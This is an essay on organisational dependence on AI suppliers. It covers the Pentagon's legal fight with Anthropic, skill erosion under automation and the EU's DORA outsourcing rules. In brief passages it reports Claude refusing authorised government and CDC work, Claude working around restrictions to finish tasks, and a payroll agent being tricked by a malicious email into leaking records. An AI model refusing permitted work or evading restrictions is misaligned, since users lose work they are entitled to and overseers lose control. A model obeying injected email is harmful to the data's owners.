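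By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people cannot inspect. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result in a parallel case under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon feared the model would then refuse work the department considered authorized and necessary. The court noted that restrictions built into Claude had stopped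 tasks for government users more than once (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Anthropic had argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that a supplier's motive was irrelevant and that "manipulate" could simply mean to control something skillfully. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, thinks the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to pressure contractors. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk merely for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

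The two rulings disagree more about the law than the facts. Lin's evidence concerned what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it, while the appeals court also worried about what Anthropic might build into a model beforehand. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas said at a May hearing that it hardly mattered whether one considered the current model or the one everyone would need three months later. The Pentagon could keep its current copy of Claude secure and still depend on Anthropic for the next one.

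A vendor can restrict a model through training, even if it has no access to the model afterward. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice. A contract allowing all lawful uses would not have prevented those refusals, because they came from the product rather than its terms of use. Tests before deployment can find refusals of routine work, but they are less likely to find refusals that occur only in situations nobody thought to test.

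The appeals court therefore identified a real form of dependence, whether or not the designation was justified. But it is a poor reason to single out Anthropic, because every provider shapes its models through training. A bank or hospital depends on its provider in much the same way as the Pentagon does, usually with fewer protections.

The dispute also gives a rough idea of how long it takes to stop using an AI system. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, blocked Claude immediately, while the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

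### Managing a model like an employee

A company that cannot fully control a model can still limit what the model can access. In October 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under an outsider's influence. He said an authorized person should always be able to stop the model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. Microsoft sells software for managing access to company systems, so it would profit if companies took this advice, but the advice is still sensible.

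Employers have powers over their own staff that clients lack over a vendor's staff. An employer can decide which files each person opens, divide a sensitive job between two people, watch the work as it happens and change instructions at once. It can start a new clerk on small payments and raise her limit as she proves reliable. A client mostly sees what its vendor delivers and leaves the vendor to supervise its own people.

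These powers suit an AI system that works in the company's own files. Suppose a payroll agent can open all 20,000 personnel records but needs only the 50 that changed this week. If a malicious email tricks it into sending records to an outsider, the company could lose all 20,000. If the agent could open only the 50 it needs, the company could lose no more than those. The limit works whether the agent is careless, misled or pursuing its own aims, so the company can set it without first determining which of these is likely.

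The comparison with employees is weakest where another company can change the model. A hosted model resembles a temporary worker whose agency can retrain him overnight and send him back under the same name. The client would have to check him again after each change, but cannot do so if nobody tells it about the change. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top-secret clearance, while Katsas expected the Pentagon to need a new model after three months.

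Dividing a job as a safeguard also works less well when two copies of one AI model do both parts. Firms usually guard against fraud like that at Barings by having one person trade and another keep the records. But a forged invoice that gets past the copy that enters payments will probably get past the copy that approves them, so a person or a conventional program should do one of the two jobs.

Being able to stop a model mid-task helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and models often work too fast for that. Stopping can also leave a task half done. If a payroll agent has paid 1,200 of 2,000 employees when a manager stops it, the company needs a reliable record of who has received what before it can safely restart. An employee could usually explain how far she had got, but a company should not rely on the agent's own account.

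Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026 for its own models, puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing the task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This is stricter than what many managers expect of their staff, who often earn praise for getting around an obstacle. The requirement is a reasonable response to incidents like those in which Claude worked around restrictions to finish a task.

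Microsoft's draft cannot yet reassure customers. The company had not used the draft in training at the time of publication, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even if a model followed the draft perfectly, it would still be unclear who should control the model when the provider and the customer disagree. In the Pentagon dispute, both sides wanted people in charge but could not agree on whose limits should apply.

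Such a model would also leave more work unfinished. If it correctly stops at a restriction on the evening before payday, 2,000 people still expect their wages in the morning, so someone at the company has to know how to finish the payroll without it.

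## Whether expertise disappears faster than under outsourcing

A company that has left its payroll to AI for several years may not employ anyone who could finish the job by hand. It can lose that ability in three ways:

- People who know the work leave, and nobody replaces them.
- People who stay get out of practice. This is skill erosion, the loss of the ability to do or judge a task through no longer doing it.
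- People who join later never learn the work.

A company can lose its payroll experts in a week if it lays off the payroll department. Skill erosion takes longer and is harder to see, because the same people still work there. A lack of trained beginners may do no visible damage until experienced staff retire.

A company that outsources payroll has little reason to keep its payroll clerks, so many leave or move to the vendor when the contract starts. If the company hands payroll to AI instead, it may keep several clerks to handle unusual cases, so its own expertise could disappear more slowly than under outsourcing. The main worry about AI is that the expertise may disappear outside the company too.

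### Where the know-how goes

A client that regrets outsourcing its payroll can hire some of the vendor's clerks, or pay another vendor that employs people like them. If most companies hand payroll to AI, a company that wants to take it back may find nobody to hire. Lovett makes this point about whole professions: recruitment moves experts between employers but can't produce new ones on demand.

In a hypothetical country with 1,000 payroll specialists, 5% retire each year and 50 beginners replace them. If companies outsource the work of 400 specialists and the vendors hire all of them, the country still has 1,000. If companies give the work to AI and stop training beginners, 599 specialists remain after ten years, and many of those will be out of practice. If companies train half as many beginners instead of none, 799 remain.

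Hiring expertise back from a vendor can be harder than this suggests. The vendor's clerks may live in another country or prefer their current job. They may know payroll law well but not know why one client pays its night-shift welders a special bonus.

Expertise can also survive the arrival of AI. Some companies will keep doing the work by hand, at least for a while, and the people who set up and test AI systems have to understand part of that work. A company that lost access to one model could use another to teach its staff payroll law. But beginners can't easily tell when an explanation is wrong. Lovett argues that checking AI's work takes deep knowledge of the subject, which people have usually gained by doing the work themselves.

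The comparison also assumes that the vendor's own staff do the work. Vendors buy automation too, so a client may have outsourced a function to a firm whose staff no longer know how to perform it.

### An accounting firm that forgot part of its job

This happened at a Northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) give the pseudonym AccComp in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. They conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the firm. They had set out to study automation in accounting generally and discovered the problem when three experienced accountants said they were struggling to do part of their job without the software they had relied on.

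One of AccComp's units did the accounts of other companies, including energy companies with complex needs. It had to track depreciation, the loss in value of their buildings, vehicles and machines. In AccComp's country, a company's accounts and its tax reports can treat depreciation differently. Suppose the accounts spread the cost of a €100,000 machine evenly over ten years, while the tax rules allow a deduction of 25% of the remaining value each year. The two figures differ by €15,000 in the first year and €8,750 in the second, and someone has to carry the total of €23,750 forward. If nobody does so for several years, it becomes hard to find where the mismatch began.

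AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought specialized software. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the software calculated the figures and produced a report that looked just like the tax authority's form. It also suggested answers to the authority's questions and could show the logic behind its calculations. The software's maker updated it whenever the law changed.

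Managers knew the firm should keep some expertise of its own. They chose one accountant to attend outside training and teach the rest. But they only encouraged the others to attend, and never tested what anyone knew.

In 2015, after seven years, AccComp dropped the software because it wanted all its accounting on one system. The new system had no function for fixed assets. The accountant with the special training was unhappy and left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax authority and clients began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, which the old software had done automatically. At least one accountant had not known it needed doing. AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's maker, who traced the differences with a spreadsheet and produced correct tax reports.

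All three kinds of loss contributed. The best-trained person left, an accountant with 15 years at the firm had lost practice, and two colleagues who joined around the time the software arrived had never learned the harder cases thoroughly.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the loss to two feedback loops. In the first, the software made complicated, tedious work easy at once, whereas learning to do it well would have taken the accountants long practice. Because the software was reliable, they stopped following its steps, keeping up with tax law and examining its reports. As their skill declined, the work became harder to do without the software, which gave them more reason to rely on it. In the second, managers saw the firm getting more done with the same staff and no sign of trouble, so they didn't insist on training, and the accountants paid even less attention.

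Nobody noticed because nobody had to do the work without the software. Its reports were correct whether or not the person submitting them understood them, and the tax authority had fewer questions than before. When it had questions, one accountant copied the software's suggested answers. The accountants rarely looked at the software's explanations, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think these even encouraged reliance, because people knew they could look things up if they needed to. A client judging AccComp by its errors and response times would have thought its accountants were getting better.

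The accountants regained the skill by doing the work. They studied old client files and spreadsheets to see how the software had reached its figures, read its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. AccComp held workshops on example cases, required outside training and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to drop the software, their skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again, but it now expected the team to try to solve problems before turning to its leader.

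The case shows that seven years was long enough to lose the skill, but the loss may have happened much sooner, since nobody tested the accountants along the way. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same firm, gives the period of use as over a decade, so the length of exposure is also a little uncertain. Only four of the people interviewed had lost the skill themselves, and they described the loss from memory.

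AccComp's software also differed from modern AI models in that it followed fixed rules for one kind of accounting and was almost always right. People who see a model make mistakes have a reason to stay alert, so their skills might erode more slowly. As models become more reliable, however, their users will have about as little reason to stay alert as AccComp's accountants did.

AI also looks worse because the lost expertise may not survive at the supplier. AccComp's know-how had survived at a small specialist company whose consultants understood both the software and the tax rules. But the developer of a general-purpose AI model may employ nobody who knows a particular country's depreciation rules, and its engineers might not be able to rebuild the model's reasoning in a spreadsheet.

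### What happened to doctors' skills

To measure skill loss directly, researchers need a task that people do both with and without AI, and recorded results. Colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, provides both. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination, and hospitals track the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

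Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that experienced doctors detected adenomas less often when working without AI after its use had become routine. They found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of unassisted colonoscopies, down from 28.4%.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the objections to the study. It covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although one would expect both to fall if the doctors had lost skill. An earlier trial found that similar AI didn't improve detection, which makes it harder to explain how doctors came to depend on it. Other trials, however, found large improvements.

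The patients examined before and after the change also differed in ways that affect detection. In a Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 56% of patients having a follow-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, but in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If a tenth of a clinic's patients shifted from the first group to the second, its detection rate would fall by about 4 percentage points even if no doctor's skill changed.

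Pedersen and colleagues had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

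AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the doctors stopped using it, neither group performed significantly better or worse than before. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

This is fairly good evidence against a large and lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The raw figures in Budzyń's study correspond to a ratio of 0.73, just outside that interval, although the two studies counted different things. The interval still allows for a fall in detection from 28.3% to about 23%, which would matter greatly to patients.

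Budzyń's doctors were still using AI in some examinations when they were tested, while Pedersen's had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their design could also have missed a short dip in performance. If a doctor was rusty for the first 20 examinations without AI and fine for the next 80, the average would barely show it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, long enough for ordinary practice to hide some loss of skill.

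A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years and found that doctors' unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Sinonquel, in *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary learning could also have affected the result. Sánchez's review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), concludes that the evidence of harm doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

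All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves, and the AI only pointed things out. A clerk whose company has handed payroll to AI may go a year without calculating a payslip. The colonoscopy studies are therefore better evidence about people who work alongside AI than about people who have stopped doing the work.

Research on pilots suggests that companies should worry most about employees losing the ability to notice and diagnose problems and decide how to respond. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which pilots who relied on automation largely kept their manual flying skills but got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A payroll clerk might similarly remember how to calculate overtime but fail to notice that the system had applied the wrong rule. Reviewing the AI's work might preserve that ability, but only if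 the clerk has time to think about each case, which is unlikely when output has doubled or tripled.

### Learning with AI

Experiments can test more directly whether beginners learn less with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. The 52 participants, mostly junior engineers according to InfoQ (2026), took a quiz after two coding tasks. Those who used AI scored 17% lower and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, describes the gap as nearly two letter grades.

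How participants used AI seems to have mattered a lot. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may simply have been keener to learn.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with ordinary adults recruited online. Participants worked through a series of problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The table gives the results for those three problems.

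| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment may well exaggerate the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could reach 3 by copying its answers. The AI group therefore kept some weak participants who would have been excluded from the other group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI became available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

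In that second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. That group later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were weaker to begin with, though they may still have been less motivated.

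Liu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about missed practice, and perhaps about willingness to struggle, than about the erosion of an established skill. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot does not erase what someone knows about fractions, but the people without AI had just practiced on 11 or 12 problems, while those who asked the chatbot for answers had not. An accountant with a tax deadline also has more reason to persist than a participant who can skip a problem and still get paid. The researchers tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

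Other experiments have found that AI can help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the evidence on both sides. In a supervised trial with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that people given access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when later tested without it. This would move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was largest among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

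In a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, researchers randomly assigned students to practice mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4 or with neither, so the students' own choices can't explain the differences in their results. The ordinary version improved practice scores by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. The version that gave hints improved practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm in the exam. An employer could apparently avoid some of the damage by changing how the AI responds to beginners.

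An employer may not notice that expertise is being lost, because ordinary performance figures can hide it. Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. They did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered but better on unsupervised ones. A manager who sees only finished work is like someone who sees only the unsupervised scores.

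AI companies have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Their records of millions of conversations show what people ask for, but not what those people could do alone afterwards. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support a claim about the whole population in either direction. Past experience with calculators gives some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But a student using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, and AI can make that decision too.

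### Fewer beginners

Beginners can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. Fan cites two early studies, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) and by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), as evidence that junior hiring has declined at firms that adopt AI. Lovett, drawing on research from the United States, Britain and Germany, sees possible disruption in the occupations most exposed to AI, but acknowledges that adoption is recent and the strongest signs come from a few leading sectors.

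Companies hire fewer beginners for many reasons. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, thinks companies are using AI to justify smaller workforces, but notes that the United States lost 92,000 payroll jobs in February 2026. In a weak job market, employers may cut junior hiring whether or not they use AI. Some may also be acting on what they expect AI to do later.

Even if AI caused a decline in junior hiring, that alone would not prove that expertise is disappearing. Companies that outsourced payroll also stopped hiring junior payroll clerks, but the vendors hired some instead. A better measure is junior hiring across the whole occupation, including at vendors. If it fell at companies that adopt AI but rose by a similar amount elsewhere, the pattern would look much like outsourcing, while a fall everywhere would support Lovett's warning.

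The effects of such a fall would take years to appear. Suppose a beginner takes eight years to become a payroll specialist, and the country with 1,000 specialists halved its hiring of beginners in 2025. It would still have 1,000 specialists in 2033, because people hired before the cut would have kept qualifying until then. The total would then fall by 25 in the first year and by about 200 within ten years. If companies reversed the cut in 2033, the first additional specialists would qualify in 2041.

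Lovett expects the risk to be lower in occupations where people learn through physical work that AI can't take over, such as nursing and the building trades. AI could also shorten training. In a trial Fan describes, 968 people practiced responding with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost a standard deviation. If similar coaching worked for payroll, fewer beginners might be enough, provided companies hired them and gave them real cases.

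### Testing whether AI is faster

None of these studies measures skill loss under AI and under outsourcing on the same scale, so the claim that AI destroys expertise faster remains unproven. The best-known dates don't help much, because each company found out when it next needed the skill. AccComp discovered its loss after seven years, and Boeing announced its first 787 delay six years after Hart-Smith's warning. AccComp might have found the same problem in 2011 if it had dropped its software then, and it might still be unaware of the problem if it had kept the software.

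A better study would follow several dozen companies of similar size that are considering changing how they run payroll. Some would outsource it, some would hand it to AI, and some would keep it as it was. Ideally, the researchers would assign companies to these groups at random. Few companies would agree to that, so the researchers would probably have to compare companies that had already decided, and would be less sure that the choice caused any difference they found.

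Everyone who knew the work would process a set of old payslips without AI, once before the change and then every six months for five years afterwards. The set would include unusual bonus rules and a few planted errors. The researchers would also test people who had left, people who joined later and the vendor's staff. They could then see how much of the loss came from departures, lack of practice and lack of training.

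The table gives invented results for two companies, each of which began with ten people who could pass the test.

| People who can pass after three years | Payroll outsourced | Payroll handed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Still at the company | 1 | 3 |
| At the vendor or another employer | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 4 |

With these results, outsourcing would have reduced payroll expertise faster within the company, while AI would have reduced it faster in the wider labor pool. The company would be better able to notice a wrong payslip next month if it had used AI, but would find it easier to rebuild a payroll department if it had outsourced.

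The study would have to be much larger than those on colonoscopy or AccComp. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80%, the researchers would need about 200 people in each group, and more if colleagues tend to gain or lose skill together.

They could also vary how people work with AI. Fan proposes linking records of people's AI use, with their consent, to later tests without AI, while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. In the payroll study, some clerks could receive finished payslips to approve, while others calculated a few themselves before seeing the AI's version. If only the second group kept its skill, the first group's loss would be due to how the company used AI rather than an unavoidable result of adopting it.

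Finally, each company would run one month's payroll by hand, and the researchers would measure how long it took to get every payslip right. Recovery time matters because a skill that people lose in six months but recover in two weeks is a smaller problem than one they lose in five years and take two years to rebuild.

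## Outsourcing rules applied to AI suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) turns much of what organizations learned from outsourcing into legal duties. It has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and other financial firms that buy computing and data services. It requires banks to plan and test something like running a month's payroll by hand to learn how long it takes, which few companies would do voluntarily. The EU adopted DORA two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so its drafters can hardly have had language models in mind. Applying it to a hosted model is therefore a fair test of how well the lessons of outsourcing carry over to AI.

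The law addresses a real problem. Outside suppliers caused about a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026).

The strictest duties cover services that support "critical or important functions", in the wording of the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library. A bank must tell its supervisor when it plans to buy such a service and when an existing function becomes critical. The second duty is easy to miss with AI, because a model that helps staff draft loan memos in January may be making most of the loan decisions by December under the same contract.

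### Rehearsing an exit

For each critical function it outsources, a bank needs a documented and tested plan for leaving the supplier. It must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its legal duties or giving its customers worse service. The plan has to identify alternatives and show how the bank would move the work to another supplier or bring it back in-house. The contract must also oblige the old supplier to keep working during a transition period. These rules address the risk that a supplier fails or its service gets worse after the bank has come to depend on it.

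A bank can easily test part of a switch between AI suppliers by running a rival model alongside its current one. But if the bank uses a hosted model to decide 10,000 loan applications a day, sending copies of 500 to a rival wouldn't show whether the rival could handle all 10,000 on a day when other banks were switching too.

Taking the work back is much harder to rehearse convincingly. If a loan officer needs 15 minutes per application, 10,000 applications take 2,500 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 313 people. A bank that has kept 20 loan officers could decide 640 a day. Its plan might still work if it specified which applicants come first and how long the others would wait, but a plan that said only that lending would return in-house would be unrealistic.

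The transition period is the weakest part. It protects a bank when a supplier wants to end a contract, and the bank could use it to keep an old model running past its retirement date. It would not have helped in June 2026, when a government order made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. A bank that relies on a hosted model should have at least one exit plan that assumes no transition period.

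### Concentration behind the contracts

Before signing a contract, a bank has to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already depends on that supplier, or a closely connected one, for other critical functions. The aim is to stop one failure from disabling several functions.

With AI, the shared dependence may be on a supplier with which the customer has no contract. Suppose a bank buys software from ten unrelated vendors, and six of them use the same model. If the six services failed independently, each on 1% of days, all six would fail together about one day in a trillion, but if they all need a model that fails on 1% of days, they fail together one day in a hundred. DORA requires the bank to keep a register of its technology contracts, but the bank can discover this overlap only if the vendors disclose whose model they use. It is also doubtful whether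 two vendors count as "closely connected" merely because they buy from the same AI developer.

The rule also deals mainly with suppliers that become unavailable, and barely covers suppliers that stay available and make the same mistakes. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). The article reports a speech in which Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, discussed risks that build up across many institutions, including the risk that firms with similar models react in the same way. A bank can't detect this risk in its own assessment because it doesn't know what its competitors use, so only a supervisor that collects the registers could see it.

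### What an audit can find

For critical functions, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". Without these rights, a bank has to rely on the supplier's own account of its security, staffing and backups. Large technology companies had little reason to grant them to customers who could only ask.

An AI provider could not cope if every client used its full right to inspect. If 2,000 financial firms each spent one week a year at its offices, about 40 audit teams would be there at any time. DORA therefore lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other clients' rights, and it allows clients to share auditors. Most banks will probably get a certificate or a shared report instead of inspecting the provider themselves.

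An inspection can establish whether a provider controls access to its machines, keeps each customer's data separate and deletes what it promised to delete, which a bank can't check from outside. It is less useful for predicting how the model will treat the bank's loan applicants. When a vendor's staff make the decisions, an auditor can read their procedures and ask a clerk why she rejected someone, but an auditor can't work out a lending policy from a model's parameters. The bank can learn more by testing the model on its own cases, which doesn't require a right to audit the provider.

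Both methods miss some faults. Burnat and Davidson cite research finding that a rigorous audit requires access to the model's parameters, training data and evaluation records as well as the ordinary customer interface. They add that providers and auditors may negotiate which data and measures an audit covers and what the auditor can publish. DORA requires a bank to check that its auditors have the right skills when a service is technically complex, but few bank auditors could learn much from a model's parameters even if a provider handed them over.

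Outside auditors appointed on behalf of all customers might fill some of the gap, because one expert team with deep access could find things that 2,000 separate bank audits would miss. On December 3, 2026, Reuters reported a White House timetable under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

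It would be a poor replacement for a customer's own rights, though, because the commitments are voluntary and each auditor will work for the company it examines. An auditor of a company's internal controls also has no particular reason to check whether a model reads payslips correctly. The arrangement would be much more useful to banks if they could see the findings and question the auditor.

### Learning that the model has changed

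DORA requires a supplier to give advance notice if it plans to change where it processes data. For critical functions, the supplier must also report any development that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. Neither duty clearly covers retraining a model or adjusting its filters.

If the service levels in a bank's contract cover only availability and response time, a model could start rejecting a different 2% of loan applicants while meeting every target. DORA calls for precise quantitative and qualitative targets, so a bank could include accuracy on an agreed set of cases. The supplier would then have to report a change that threatened that accuracy, and the change could give the bank grounds to end the contract.

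The bank can also watch for changes itself by running the same set of past applications through the model every night. If a change alters 0.5% of decisions, a set of 100 applications has about a 39% chance of including at least one whose decision changes. With 1,000 applications, the chance is over 99%. But some models answer the same question differently on different occasions, an instability that Gabison and Xian discuss in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). The bank therefore first has to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

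When a bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the model changes only when the bank changes it. DORA's contract rules then have little to apply to, because the developer provides no continuing service and may not know that the bank uses the model. Nobody owes the bank notice, help after an incident or compensation.

### Long chains of suppliers

A bank's contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract critical work and on what conditions. The bank also has to consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent it or its supervisor from monitoring the work. Boeing's 787 program showed why this matters when some suppliers passed engineering work on to their own subcontractors.

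AI can lengthen the chain of suppliers without anyone deciding to lengthen it. A bank may buy loan software from a vendor that calls an AI provider's model, which runs on a cloud company's machines. The vendor may have added the model after the bank signed. In *AI agents*, the Australian law firm Allens' guide to outsourcing contracts, Mottau and McNamara advise customers to find out whether existing vendors already use AI without contract terms that cover it. They also warn that vendors often try to pass on the AI developer's terms, which may weaken the terms the customer negotiated.

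Suppose the vendor promises the bank 180 days' notice before it withdraws a feature, but the AI provider has promised the vendor only 60. The bank effectively has 60 days' notice, because the vendor might pay damages after that but can't keep the model running. The same applies to audits, since a vendor can't grant access to offices it has no right to enter itself.

Mottau and McNamara recommend keeping a clear record of which decisions AI agents made and by what criteria, and agreeing on who keeps the agents when the contract ends. The second recommendation has no close parallel in older outsourcing, where a departing vendor's clerks take their experience with them. A customer might be able to keep an agent trained on its own data, if the contract gives it that right and the underlying model remains available.

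### Supervising the suppliers directly

A single bank has little influence over a company that serves thousands of others, so DORA also lets EU supervisors oversee critical suppliers directly. The three authorities responsible for banking, insurance and securities markets published their first list of these suppliers in November 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). PwC Legal lists 19 names, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Accenture and Bloomberg.

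Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Officials at a Paris conference on December 2, 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that the authorities will update the list every year.

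Under the current list, a bank that uses Google's Gemini through Google Cloud buys from a designated supplier in the same group as the model's developer. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon also buys from a designated supplier, but Anthropic, which trains the model, is not designated. Supervisors can ask Amazon about its subcontractors, but that is an indirect way to learn about Claude.

Designation would give the supervisor limited powers over AI developers. The supervisor could demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes, including changes to contract terms that could create a single point of failure. It would also examine how easily customers can move their data and applications elsewhere, which a bank needs to know when planning its exit.

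A supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an investigation faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The maximum total is about 0.5% of annual turnover, or about $250 million for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. A supplier that rejects a recommendation does not face this penalty, although national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of its service.

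These powers are weaker still outside the EU, where the supervisor can inspect premises only if the supplier consents and the local authority doesn't object. Clancy and Pielichata raised this kind of doubt about cloud companies in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026). The limit on inspections would matter more for AI developers that do most of their training and research in the United States. However, a designated company from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months if financial firms are to keep using it.

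Britain has a similar system. Its regulators began overseeing Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle on July 13, 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). In November the Treasury added five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the Treasury to use these powers for both AI and cloud providers (Financial Institutions News, 2026).

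The committee had good reason to press the point. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of high-materiality systems, roughly those that matter most to a firm (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026).

Elsewhere, supervisors have mostly dealt with banks rather than their AI suppliers. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that regulators have been asking banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover generative AI and AI agents, and place the duties on the financial institutions that use them.

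### The firm remains responsible

Under DORA, a bank that uses outside technology services remains "fully responsible" for meeting its legal obligations at all times. Without this rule, a bank could escape a duty by paying somebody else to perform it. The bank remains responsible even when regulators oversee its suppliers directly. In Britain too, firms remain responsible for due diligence, risk management and contingency planning, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

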